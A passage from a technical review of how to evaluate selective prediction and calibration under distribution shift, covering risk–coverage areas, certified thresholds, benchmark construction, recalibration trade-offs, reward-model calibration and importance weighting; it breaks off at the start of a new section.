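When the predictions are the same and only the confidence scores differ, a measure of ranking alone would be more useful. The excess area was an attempt at one. It subtracts the area of the best possible order, so in the five-answer example it is 0.197 − 0.13 = 0.067. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the excess area still depends on accuracy. Random confidences give an excess of 0.09 for a classifier with 90% accuracy and 0.25 for one with 70%, though the ranking is equally useless in both. The excess area is also unreliable for comparing whole systems, since it improves by about 8% for the worse copy in Ding and colleagues' example.

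The best possible order is also unattainable if outcomes are partly random. If every answer has an independent 70% chance of being right, nobody can sort them in advance, yet the excess is still 0.25. (Regret–coverage curves try to remove this unavoidable part.)

A different problem is the weight that AURC puts on the most confident predictions. An early error stays in the accepted set at every later step. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, prove that in a large population AURC is simply an error rate in which each error has the weight

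−ln(1 − G)

where G is the share of inputs with lower confidence. The weights average 1 over all inputs. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, one at the edge of the top 1% has 4.6, and one at the edge of the top 0.1% has 6.9.

Traub and colleagues found a case on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where these weights reversed a comparison. One method was more accurate than another and ranked its errors better, but had a worse AURC. It made 446 errors, and four of them caused the peaks in its curve up to about 27% coverage. Both methods' most confident errors were on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC was partly measuring mistakes in the dataset.

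AURC also treats all errors alike. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that when some errors do more harm than others, two systems with the same AURC can differ in usefulness, and the ranking of two systems can reverse. In the five-answer example, the area is 0.197 whether the more harmful mistake is the third answer or the fifth, but a user who accepts three or four answers would much prefer it to be the fifth.

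### Generalized risk

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the total number of inputs, rather than by the number accepted. This generalized risk is the chance that an input gets a wrong answer and the system accepts it. For the five answers it is 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, and the average is 0.16.

In a large sample, the area under the generalized curve, or AUGRC, has a simple formula:

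AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Here a is again the accuracy and AUROC is the failure AUROC. The first term is the loss from imperfect ranking and the second is the loss from inaccuracy, so improving either one always improves the score. In the example, five of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer are ranked correctly, so the formula gives (1/6) × 0.24 + ½ × 0.16 = 0.12. The simple average is 0.16 because it uses the height of the curve at the end of each step, while the formula joins the points with straight lines, starting from zero. The difference is the error rate divided by 2n, which is negligible when n is in the thousands.

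Two other orders of the same five answers show what has changed. Both have a failure AUROC of 1/2:

| Order | AURC | Average generalized risk |
|---|---|---|
| wrong, right, right, right, wrong | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| right, wrong, right, wrong, right | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Traub and colleagues ranked thirteen confidence scores by each measure on six image datasets. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets.

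Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, kept the excess area instead of adopting the lighter weights, because no analyst will ever review a confident error. Their two rankings still agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91. Confident errors are also the main worry on unfamiliar data, but a small test set may contain only three or four, and some may be labelling mistakes. It seems best to report both areas and check the most confident errors one by one.

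Neither area is a substitute for the risk at the coverage someone plans to use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method that has a good area because it does well at 50–70% coverage, but it does worse than its rival at 80%.

### Normalized areas and a test on molecules

A normalized area puts the excess on a scale where 0 is the best possible order and 1 is a random one:

normalized area = (AURC − best AURC) / (random AURC − best AURC)

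For the five answers this is (0.197 − 0.13) / (0.4 − 0.13) = 0.25.

*When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) used this scale to compare confidence scores for identifying molecules from mass spectra. A network predicts the molecule's fingerprint, a list of the substructures it contains, and ranks up to 256 candidate molecules by how well they match it. The test molecules all differed in structure from the training molecules. An ensemble of five networks ranked the correct molecule first for 13.1% of spectra and in the top twenty for 47.6%.

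| Score used for abstaining | Normalized area, correct molecule first | Normalized area, correct molecule in top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (spread) of the candidate probabilities | 0.347 | 0.359 |
| Probability of the top candidate | 0.366 | 0.498 |
| Disagreement over the order of the top 20 | 0.524 | 0.324 |
| Number of candidates | 0.548 | 0.390 |
| Uncertainty of the fingerprint | 0.917 | 0.911 |
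| Distance to the nearest training spectra | 0.985 | 0.929 |

Distance from the training data barely helped in deciding which identifications to trust, even though every test molecule was new. Uncertainty about the fingerprint did little better. Jürgens and colleagues explain that a confidently predicted fingerprint doesn't help if several candidates have nearly the same one, while an uncertain prediction may be enough if the candidates are very different. In the top-20 test, the number of candidates, which requires no model, was a better guide than the top candidate's probability, so any such comparison should include simple baselines like this one.

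A model can have a good normalized area and still have a very high risk. With only 13.1% of the first choices correct, a normalized area of 0.347 corresponds to an AURC of about 0.69, so more than two thirds of the accepted identifications would be wrong, averaged over all coverages.

### Small samples and guaranteed thresholds

With few labels, the choice of formula affects the area. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual average is equivalent to weighting each error by H_n − H_{n−r}, where r is its rank counted from the least confident input and H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. They also study a second estimator that uses the weight −ln(1 − r/(n + 1)), which is always slightly smaller. For the five answers, the first estimator gives an area of 0.197 and the second gives 0.175. Both are generally biased in small samples and approach the true value as n grows.

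The left end of the curve causes more trouble because it depends on few answers. At 1% coverage on 1,000 inputs, the model answers ten questions, so one error moves the risk by ten percentage points. Luo and colleagues ran into this problem with medical exam questions. They set each model's threshold to reach 75% accuracy on 1,272 questions and tested it on 1,273 more. The model trained for calibration fell from 81.0% (17 of 21 answers) to 72.2% (13 of 18), while the one trained for selection stayed at 78.9% (30 of 38 both times). They took this as evidence that the second model controls its errors better, but the first would also have met the target if one more of its 18 test answers had been right.

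An upper confidence bound guards against this kind of luck. If a threshold accepts m labelled examples and none is wrong, the true risk is at most 1 − δ^(1/m) with confidence 1 − δ. Gogulapati calculated similar bounds, which also allow for some errors, for five confidence scores on CIFAR-10. There were 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, so 95% confidence in all the bounds at once required δ = 0.05/315 for each. At that δ, certifying a risk of at most 5% takes at least 171 accepted examples with no errors.

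With 250 labelled images, a score based on distance in the network's internal features yielded no threshold that could be certified at the 5% target risk. With 1,000, the entropy of the class probabilities yielded a certified threshold that accepted 84.8% of the test images, and the network misclassified 2.05% of those. The observed risk is usually well below the target because the bound on the risk is conservative.

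The guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same population as the labelled ones. *ShiftGuard* tests only one trained network, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images rather than shifted ones. Jürgens and colleagues offer a similar guarantee for molecules, but they set the threshold on one half of the test spectra and checked it on the other half, so the guarantee applies only to new spectra of the same kind.

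### A fixed threshold on new data

People usually choose a threshold on familiar data and keep it when the inputs change. Both coverage and risk can then move. Suppose a model has to reach 80% confidence before it answers:

| Data and threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar data, threshold 0.8 | 80% | 2% |
| New data, threshold 0.8 | 50% | 15% |
| New data, threshold chosen afterwards | 10% | 2% |

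The last row is a point on the new data's curve, and a paper that printed only the curve could say that 2% risk is still achievable. But finding the threshold that achieves it takes labels from the new data. Without those labels, users get the risk and coverage in the middle row. Both numbers matter, because a system can keep its risk low by answering almost no questions.

The curve still helps to show what went wrong. Suppose blurry images lower every confidence score but don't change the model's answers or how the inputs rank by confidence. The curve stays the same, but a threshold of 0.8 might now accept 30% of inputs instead of 80%. A new threshold would fix that, and it could be set without labels if the aim is only to restore coverage. If the ranking has become worse, no threshold will restore the old combination of coverage and risk.

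Models do seem to get worse at ranking their answers by confidence under shift. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a hospital outside the training data. The stronger the shift, the further accuracy fell below what a perfect ranking would give. But this gap, like the excess area, also depends on the model's overall accuracy, so some of the change would happen even if the ranking stayed equally good. Failure AUROC on each dataset would help separate worse ranking from lower overall accuracy.

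Herzog and colleagues tracked both the threshold and the ranking from July 2022 to December 2024, using Android malware detectors that were first trained on apps from 2021 and then learned from 400 new labels a month. Each month they reset the threshold so that it would have referred an average of 400 apps a month to analysts over the previous six months. That quota averaged 11.7% of new apps. Across sixteen combinations of detector and confidence score, the share actually referred ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%, so the threshold missed its target even with monthly resets.

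The rankings were also poor. The detector that performed best overall was wrong on 13.0% of its most confident 1% of predictions, compared with a typical error rate of 8.1% over all predictions. Another detector's confidence score had a failure AUROC of 0.62 in the first six months and 0.48 in the last six, slightly worse than chance.

Abstaining also lowered the F1 score of the accepted predictions in nine of the sixteen cases. F1 is a measure of detection that ignores harmless apps correctly identified as harmless:

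F1 = 2 × detections / (2 × detections + false alarms + missed malware)

F1 can fall while selective risk improves. The detector with the best excess area lost 7.4 points of F1 in this test. To see how this can happen, suppose a detector checks 1,000 apps, correctly detects 50 pieces of malware and makes 50 errors. It then abstains on 30 borderline alarms, 20 of which were real malware. Its selective risk improves from 5.0% to 4.1%, but its F1 falls from 0.67 to 0.60. When one class is rare and important, a curve for that class should accompany the overall one.

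### Mixing familiar and shifted inputs

Some tests combine familiar and shifted inputs in a single risk–coverage curve, which can make a method look far better than it is on either kind. Suppose a test has 1,000 familiar inputs, on which a model is wrong 5% of the time, and 1,000 shifted ones, on which it is wrong half the time. The model's confidence score is higher for every familiar input than for any shifted one, but is random within each group.

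| Test data | AURC | Normalized area |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | 0.05 | 1 |
| Shifted only | 0.50 | 1 |
| Both together | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The combined result of 0.33 is slightly better than the best score for ranking the correct molecule first, even though the method can only tell the two sets apart and detects errors within each set no better than chance. This is useful when the inputs are an even mixture of the two sets, because the system will answer the familiar half first and be wrong on only 5% of it. If all the inputs are shifted, the error rate will be 50% at every coverage.

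Pooling predictions can distort the result even without a deliberate shift. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) trained and recalibrated a classifier five times on different parts of its data. According to the paper, one curve for all five sets of predictions can have an appreciably different area from the average of five separate curves, because a confidence of 0.9 may not mean the same thing in each set. Herzog and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking each month's apps separately.

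## Building labelled tests under distribution shift

Every measure described so far needs labelled examples from the population of interest. When that population differs from the training data, testers usually get these examples by corrupting in-distribution inputs, collecting data from another place or time, or leaving whole groups out of training. These shifts affect confidence differently, so a model can pass one test and fail another.

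### Corrupted copies in graded steps

The easiest option is to corrupt an existing labelled test set. ImageNet-C applies 15 standard corruptions, such as blur, fog and low contrast, to ImageNet photographs, each at five severities. Some studies use a few more. The original labels still apply because the corruptions don't change which object is in the photograph. The familiar and shifted tests therefore contain the same objects in the same proportions, so any change in calibration must come from the image quality. Comparing the five severities also shows how quickly calibration fails as the damage increases.

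Corruptions with the same severity grade can do very different amounts of harm. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tests prediction sets, which are lists of classes that should include the right one with a chosen probability, using thresholds from clean images. At severity 5, the sets included the right class for 74.6% of photographs with altered brightness but only 5.3% of those with altered contrast. Even at severity 3, the figure for altered contrast was 60.0%, lower than for the most severe change in brightness. The sets for severe contrast changes averaged only 0.32 classes because 75.7% of them were empty, so their small size was not a sign of precision.

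Corrupted copies also add less evidence than the same number of distinct photographs would. Applying 15 corruptions at five severities to 10,000 photographs produces 750,000 images, but they show the same 10,000 scenes. Bootstrap intervals should therefore be computed by resampling the original photographs, keeping all the copies of each one together.

### New hospitals, new cameras, later years

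Natural shifts are closer to what users will meet. The WILDS collection, for example, includes wildlife photographs from new camera locations, satellite images from different years and product reviews by new reviewers. But several things usually change at once. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested chest X-ray models on a second collection that differed in scanners, patients and disease prevalence. A rise in calibration error on that collection would not show which change was responsible, or whether the simple correction for label shift would be enough.

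When accuracy falls under distribution shift, the cause is sometimes mostly in the network. Seligmann and colleagues left a set of tissue images out of their main comparison because much of the accuracy loss on them came from batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values.

The way people select the new data can also create miscalibration. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) uses two natural variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 newer photographs collected by the original procedure. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs chosen because ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, got them wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look badly overconfident on a collection of its own mistakes, since its accuracy there would be zero. ResNet-50 is one of the models tested in the paper, so this selection partly explains its poor result on ImageNet-A.

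### Groups left out of training

A tester can also withhold whole groups from training, as gap splits do for numerical inputs. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained classifiers to sort photographs into broad categories such as "dog", then tested them on subtypes missing from the training data. The correct label for an unfamiliar breed was still "dog". In their largest test, with 25 categories, the networks were trained on 383 subtypes and tested on 3,872 new ones. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Its ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.217.

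They then compared the effect of new subtypes with that of image corruption. Because confidence should fall further when accuracy does, they set each corruption to the severity that reduced ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the new subtypes did. On average across four datasets, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 percentage points and new subtypes by only 9.9. A model whose confidence falls appropriately on blurred photographs may therefore still be overconfident on sharp photographs of things absent from its training data. I expect many real shifts to be of the second kind, since data on new products, species and molecules is rarely corrupted in this way.

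Withholding a group is harder with large pretrained models, which may have already been trained on it. Su and colleagues therefore trained their main networks from scratch. The 3,872 new subtypes come from a larger version of ImageNet. Four of the six models that Hekler and colleagues tested had been trained on that version, so the subtypes would not be new to those models.

### Keeping the new data out of tuning

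Calibration on new data is easy to achieve with labels from those data. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests ten image classifiers on a natural variant of their test set, with prediction sets meant to include the right class 80% of the time. The sets included it 66.2% of the time when thresholds were set on familiar images. When thresholds were set on 1,000 of the new images, coverage on the other 1,000 was 80.1%.

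As with abstention thresholds, a user without new labels gets only the first result. A paper that reports only the second has to state this and give the number of labels.

Fitting a threshold or a temperature on the shifted test data uses that data for tuning, and so does choosing a training setting, a stopping point or the best of ten methods by its score on the shifted test. Data used for tuning can also leak into the test as corrupted copies. To prevent this, Hekler and colleagues, who fitted their recalibration on a tenth of the ImageNet test photographs, removed the corrupted versions of those photographs from the shifted tests.

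### The benchmarks of 2019 and 2023

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of this kind. They used 16 image corruptions at five severities, rotated digits, newsgroup posts and 37 million records of online advertisements. In the advertising data, they created a shift by replacing categories with random ones at a controlled rate. Their methods included dropout, ensembles of ten networks, several Bayesian approximations and temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's logits by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. A larger T lowers confidence. They chose T using only unshifted data.

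Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on images from the training distribution and on mild corruptions, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose sharply on severe ones. On the advertising data, its Brier score under shift was worse than the unscaled model's. Ensembles did best on most tasks, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

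Some tests use inputs that have no right answer. One shows photographs of house numbers to a network trained only to classify animals and vehicles, and checks whether its confidence is low. This is useful for testing whether a model can detect unfamiliar inputs, but it can't measure calibration, because every answer the network can give is wrong.

In 2023, Seligmann and colleagues tested newer Bayesian methods on natural shifts, using six WILDS datasets. On image classification, ensembles were again more accurate and usually less overconfident than single networks. Ensembling mainly lowers confidence, so it improves calibration only when the single networks are overconfident. On the wildlife photographs, one Bayesian method was already well calibrated, and an ensemble of networks trained with it was the most underconfident of all the methods.

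Ensembles brought almost no benefit for text. Seligmann and colleagues suspect the members stayed too similar because they all started from the same pretrained network. That can't be the whole explanation, since their image ensembles also started from a shared network and still improved.

### How a calibration error can fall as a model gets worse

Seligmann and colleagues also reported a signed version of ECE, which leaves out the absolute value:

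signed gap = Σ_b (n_b / n) · (accuracy in b − average confidence in b) = overall accuracy − average confidence

The bins drop out because the weighted accuracies add up to the overall accuracy and the weighted confidences add up to the overall confidence. A positive gap means the model is underconfident on average, and a negative gap means it is overconfident. The gap can hide errors that cancel, as can the paper's signed measure for intervals. But in the paper's experiments the size of the gap was usually very close to the ECE, because most models erred in one direction on nearly all their predictions.

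The sign mattered a great deal for Hekler and colleagues. They compared three older image classifiers (ResNet, ViT and Swin) with three newer ones from the early 2020s (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. Of these, 95 came from 19 corruptions at five severities, and the other two were ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A.

On familiar photographs, the newer models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt's accuracy was 86.2% and its ECE 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. As corruption got worse, the older models' ECE rose and the newer models' ECE fell. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, where ECE rose by 0.016–0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022–0.037 for the newer ones.

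It would be easy to conclude that the newer models become better at judging their own answers when photographs are unfamiliar. The arithmetic suggests something less impressive. Take a simplified two-class model that gives every input in a test set the same confidence:

| Test data | Accuracy | Confidence | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
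| Familiar | 0.86 | 0.78 | +0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Badly corrupted | 0.50 | 0.62 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Between the first two rows, accuracy falls by 16 percentage points and confidence by only 7. The model started eight points underconfident, so this nine-point shift toward overconfidence nearly eliminates its ECE. The same changes would take an older model that started with an accuracy of 0.82 and a confidence of 0.86 from a gap of −0.04 to −0.13, more than tripling its ECE.

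Cancellation is only part of the explanation. Hekler and colleagues also found that confidence drifted less, relative to accuracy, in newer models than in older ones, and ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shifts. ECE alone can't show whether a model's calibration error under shift is low because its confidence drifted little or because its initial miscalibration offset the drift.

A report on shifted data should give the accuracy, average confidence and a proper score next to the ECE, for the familiar data and for each shift. Average confidence minus accuracy gives the signed gap. The proper score penalizes vague forecasts, which is why Afrin and Shihab made the Brier and log scores their main outcomes and treated ECE as secondary. Calibration should also be measured separately from discrimination, which is how well a model separates the classes. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), a test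 of medical image models, the loss of discrimination under corruption had a correlation of only 0.63 with the loss of calibration.

### When recalibration does harm

The last column of the table shows the results of recalibrating the model on familiar data. Temperature scaling raises its confidence on that data from 0.78 to 0.86, which removes the calibration error. It also raises confidence on the corrupted images from 0.71 to 0.78, although accuracy on them is only 0.70. Before recalibration, the model's underconfidence had been offsetting the effect of the shift.

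This probably explains what Hekler and colleagues found with EVA. Temperature scaling increased its ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, and the three more elaborate methods they tried also increased it at those severities. Recalibration improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. ResNet and ViT, which started out overconfident, improved on both sets. Recalibration lowers the confidence of such models, which is also the correction needed under shift.

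The fitted temperature, T, is worth checking before using a model on new data. If T is below 1, recalibration has raised the model's confidence, which may introduce a new error under severe shift. If T is above 1, recalibration will probably help, but not enough.

Under severe shift, the newer models had a lower ECE than the older ones, even after recalibration. This partly agrees with *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, in which Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that the most recent models of their time were among the best calibrated. Hekler and colleagues dispute that this trend continued on familiar data.

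### Unrelated images, ensembles and the cost on familiar data

Roschewitz and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of recalibration under natural shifts, testing 420 models on eight image tasks. The shifts included new mammography scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places.

Their most surprising result was that adding photographs of textures to the familiar data used for recalibration reduced single models' calibration error under shift on all eight tasks. The textures were unrelated to the tasks, which included medical scans as well as ordinary photographs. They probably helped because a texture belongs to none of the model's classes, so including textures favours a correction that lowers confidence.

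Lowering a model's confidence to improve calibration on shifted data can worsen it on familiar data. Suppose a two-class model has 90% confidence and 90% accuracy on familiar inputs, and 80% confidence and 70% accuracy on shifted ones. Raising the temperature enough to lower confidence to 85% on familiar inputs will lower it to about 75% on shifted ones. ECE then improves from 0.10 to 0.05 on shifted inputs but worsens from 0 to 0.05 on familiar ones. The model's confidence separates the two sets no better than before. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off on several of their datasets, and it can be much worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested a Gaussian process as the last stage of satellite-image classifiers, which roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

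A fair test of a new method should compare it with the same model at a higher temperature, set so that both have the same ECE on familiar data. If the new method is no better calibrated under shift, it has only lowered confidence everywhere.

A method called energy-based calibration had performed best in earlier tests on corrupted images, but the comparison was unfair because only this method used unrelated images. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave its rivals the same textures, they found no significant difference between the methods. Researchers should declare any extra data they use, even if none of it comes from the new population.

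Roschewitz and colleagues set the number of textures at about 10% of the number of familiar calibration images, and they acknowledge that they chose this share partly because it worked well on the shifted tests. The shifted data therefore influenced the method slightly. The best share also varied between datasets, and someone facing a new shift would have no labels to find it with.

Ensembles of three models improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data. The order of the steps made a difference:

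- Recalibrating each member and then averaging gave better calibration under shift.
- Averaging first and then recalibrating gave better calibration on familiar data.

This fits the pattern in the table. Averaging models that disagree lowers confidence, and a final recalibration on data similar to the training data can partly reverse this. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, perhaps because their confidence was already low enough. The best results overall came from ensembles of models that started from large pretrained networks, with each member recalibrated before averaging.

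### Reward models for reasoning steps

Language models bring another kind of shift because a scoring model's inputs may be another model's answers. A process reward model scores a partial solution, such as the first few steps of a proof, and developers often treat the score as the probability of reaching the right answer. They use these scores to choose between attempts or decide how many more to make.

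Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested whether the scores work as probabilities. They had the language model continue each partial solution many times and counted how often it reached the right answer. This success rate estimates the true probability of success from that partial solution. Comparing a score with the success rate, rather than with a single right or wrong outcome, largely removes the irreducible loss that complicates most Brier scores.

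They used MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems similar to the reward model's training data, and problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder competition. Here are the results for one reward model and four of the six small language models:

| Language model | Solved, MATH500 | ECE, MATH500 | Solved, AIME | ECE, AIME | ECE, AIME, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.004 |
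| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.24 | 2.7% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.10 | 8.9% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.11 | 14.1% | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The reward model mostly overestimated success. Park and colleagues conclude that the overestimation was worse on harder problems, which holds for five of the six language models. They also conclude that it was worse for weaker language models. This holds on MATH500, but on AIME the order is nearly reversed, and the scores were furthest off for the model that solved the most problems. One possible reason is that a stronger model's failed attempts look more convincing.

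Temperature scaling and similar corrections typically failed on AIME because they change every score by the same rule, whatever the problem. Park and colleagues instead retrained the last layer of the reward model on solutions to 500 other questions from the MATH training set, which greatly reduced the error on AIME without using any AIME problems. The weakest model's error of 0.004 is less impressive than it looks, because that model solves only 0.4% of the problems and a constant score of zero would do about as well.

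Overestimates matter when the score sets the budget. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

N = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. A score of 0.9 calls for 2 attempts, but if the true probability is 0.2, it takes 21. With 64 attempts per problem, Llama-3.2-1B reached 47.6% on MATH500. When the original scores set the number of attempts, accuracy fell to 22.8%, about the same as with a single attempt. With the retrained scores it was 46.2%, for 64% of the computation.

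Testing on new problems is therefore not enough if the language model may change too. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that a judge's calibration can fail even when the prompts stay the same, because a new model may write longer answers or use a style the judge favours. It proposes checking the average difference between true outcomes and calibrated scores separately for each new model. This difference is the signed gap again, and measuring it requires some labelled answers from every model.

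### From one shift to another

Results from one shift often fail to carry over to another. In the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, the method that did best on rotated digits was hard to get working on larger tasks. When Hekler and colleagues retrained some of their models on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the photographs, ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attribute the reassuring pattern on ImageNet, which disappeared here, to extensive pretraining on similar images rather than to the design of the networks.

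Lehmann and colleagues ranked 16 pretrained image networks on clean satellite images and again under three families of corruption. By severity 3, a network's rank on clean images was a poor predictor of its rank on corrupted ones. On two datasets where every network received the same colour channels, those pretrained on satellite images had an average ECE of 0.023 on clean images, compared with 0.024 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Under moderate cloud, the networks pretrained on satellite images were worse calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.44 compared with 0.25.

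The best test therefore uses the shift that users expect, with labels from several separate instances of it, such as five new hospitals rather than one. When nobody knows what the shift will be, a mixture of corruptions, natural shifts and withheld groups is safer than many versions of one kind, and the number of distinct shifts matters more than the number of images. Suppose a method keeps its ECE below 0.05 on all six shifts in a benchmark, and the next shift is a random draw from the same population. At 95% confidence, the bound used earlier for error-free thresholds is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 0.39, so the method could still miss the ECE target on up to 39% of new shifts, even if each of the six tests had a million images.

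## Estimating calibration when the new data have no labels

People often have many inputs from a new population but no labels. For example, a hospital that installs a new scanner soon has thousands of images but may wait years to learn which patients fell ill. Several methods estimate calibration by combining the unlabelled inputs with labelled data from the population the model was trained on. Each method relies on an assumption about how the two populations differ that no one can confirm from the new inputs alone.

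Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to its answer on each of 1,000 new inputs. It might be right on 800 of them, or on only 300. The model, the familiar data and the new inputs are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these will give the same estimate in both, and that estimate must be wrong in at least one.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for accuracy. Even if we know the training population perfectly and the exact distribution of the new inputs, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new population only if our assumptions leave a single possibility for P(Y | X) there. The same reasoning applies to calibration.

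### The same inputs under covariate and label shift

Knowing that the shift is one of the two simplest kinds doesn't help much. Suppose a medical test is positive for 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. Half the patients in the training data are ill, so a model correctly assigns an 80% risk of illness to those who test positive and 20% to the rest. At a new clinic, only 32% of patients test positive.

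Under covariate shift, each test result still carries the same risk, so the model is perfectly calibrated at the clinic. Under label shift, the disease has become rarer. The figure of 32% then implies that 20% of the clinic's patients are ill, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. By Bayes' rule, the true risk is 50% after a positive test and about 6% after a negative one, and the calibration error is

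0.32 × 0.30 + 0.68 × 0.14 ≈ 0.19

Test results alone fit covariate shift and label shift equally well. Knowing from another source how many of the clinic's patients are ill would show which shift occurred, since the share would be 39% under covariate shift and 20% under label shift.

### Carrying a confidence threshold over

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a confidence threshold on familiar data so that the share of inputs below the threshold equals the model's error rate. The share of new inputs below that threshold is then the estimated error rate on the new data.

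For example, suppose a model is wrong on 10% of familiar inputs, and its confidence is below 70% on 10% of all familiar inputs. If its confidence is below 70% on 25% of the new inputs, its estimated accuracy on the new inputs is 75%. If its average confidence across all the new inputs is 85%, it is overconfident by an estimated ten percentage points on average.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on corrupted images, newly collected photographs, unfamiliar subtypes and several natural shifts, and found that its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that one threshold gives the right error rate in both populations, which they acknowledge must fail for some shifts. For example, one threshold is unlikely to suit both corrupted photographs and new subtypes, since Su and colleagues found that corruption lowered confidence much more than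 new subtypes did for the same loss of accuracy.

### Importance weighting

If P(Y | X) really is unchanged, familiar labels can stand in for new ones once we correct for how common each kind of input is. Let p_old(x) and p_new(x) be the frequencies of input x in the two populations, and let h(x, y) be any quantity we want to average, such as a Brier score. Then

E_new[h] = Σ_x p_new(x) Σ_y P(y | x) h(x, y)

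= Σ_x p_old(x) · w(x) · Σ_y P(y | x) h(x, y) = E_old[w · h]

where w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x) is the importance weight. The second line only multiplies and divides by p_old(x). The same weights turn the binned calibration error into an estimate for the new population:

ECE_new ≈ Σ_b | Σ_{i in b} w_i (y_i − f_i) | / Σ_i w_i

In the earlier cancer example, half of a group had a true risk of 100% and half had 20%, but at the second hospital the 20% subgroup made up three quarters of the group. Patients in that subgroup get a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and the others get 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The weighted rate of cancer is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, which is the correct rate at the second hospital, calculated without any labels from there.

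### Effective sample size

Large weights make the estimate noisy because a few labelled points then determine most of it. If every outcome has the same variance σ², the variance of a weighted average is σ² Σw² / (Σw)². An ordinary average of n points has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose that 9,990 of 10,000 labelled points have a weight of 1 and the other ten have a weight of 1,000. The sum of the weights is 19,990 and the sum of their squares is 10,009,990, so

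n_eff = 19,990² / 10,009,990 ≈ 40

The ten heavy points carry half the total weight. If the model's accuracy is about 80%, the weighted estimate of that accuracy has a standard error of about six percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for 10,000 equally weighted examples. An effective sample size of forty is also far too small for a useful ECE with fifteen bins.

A large effective sample size can mislead too. Suppose one familiar input in a million comes from a certain region, but half of the new inputs do. A sample of 10,000 familiar points will almost certainly contain none from that region. Every point then has a weight of about 0.5, and the effective sample size is the full 10,000, even though the sample contains no evidence about half of the new population. One warning sign is the average weight, which should be close to 1 in a representative sample but is about 0.5 here.

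### Regions with no familiar data

Where p_old(x) is zero, the weight is undefined, and collecting more familiar data does not help. Importance weighting therefore needs a second assumption, called overlap, that every kind of input in the new population also occurs in the familiar one. This is usually the assumption that fails for inputs far from the training data.

People also have to estimate the weights. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, train a classifier to tell new inputs from familiar ones. If it gives input x a probability c(x) of being new, the weight is proportional to c(x) / (1 − c(x)). With a random forest, c(x) was sometimes exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they limited c(x) to between 0.01 and 0.99. This limit keeps the calculation stable, but it also hides the lack of overlap when the classifier can separate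 the two populations perfectly. Afrin and Shihab's question domains were typically that easy to separate.

### Expectation consistency

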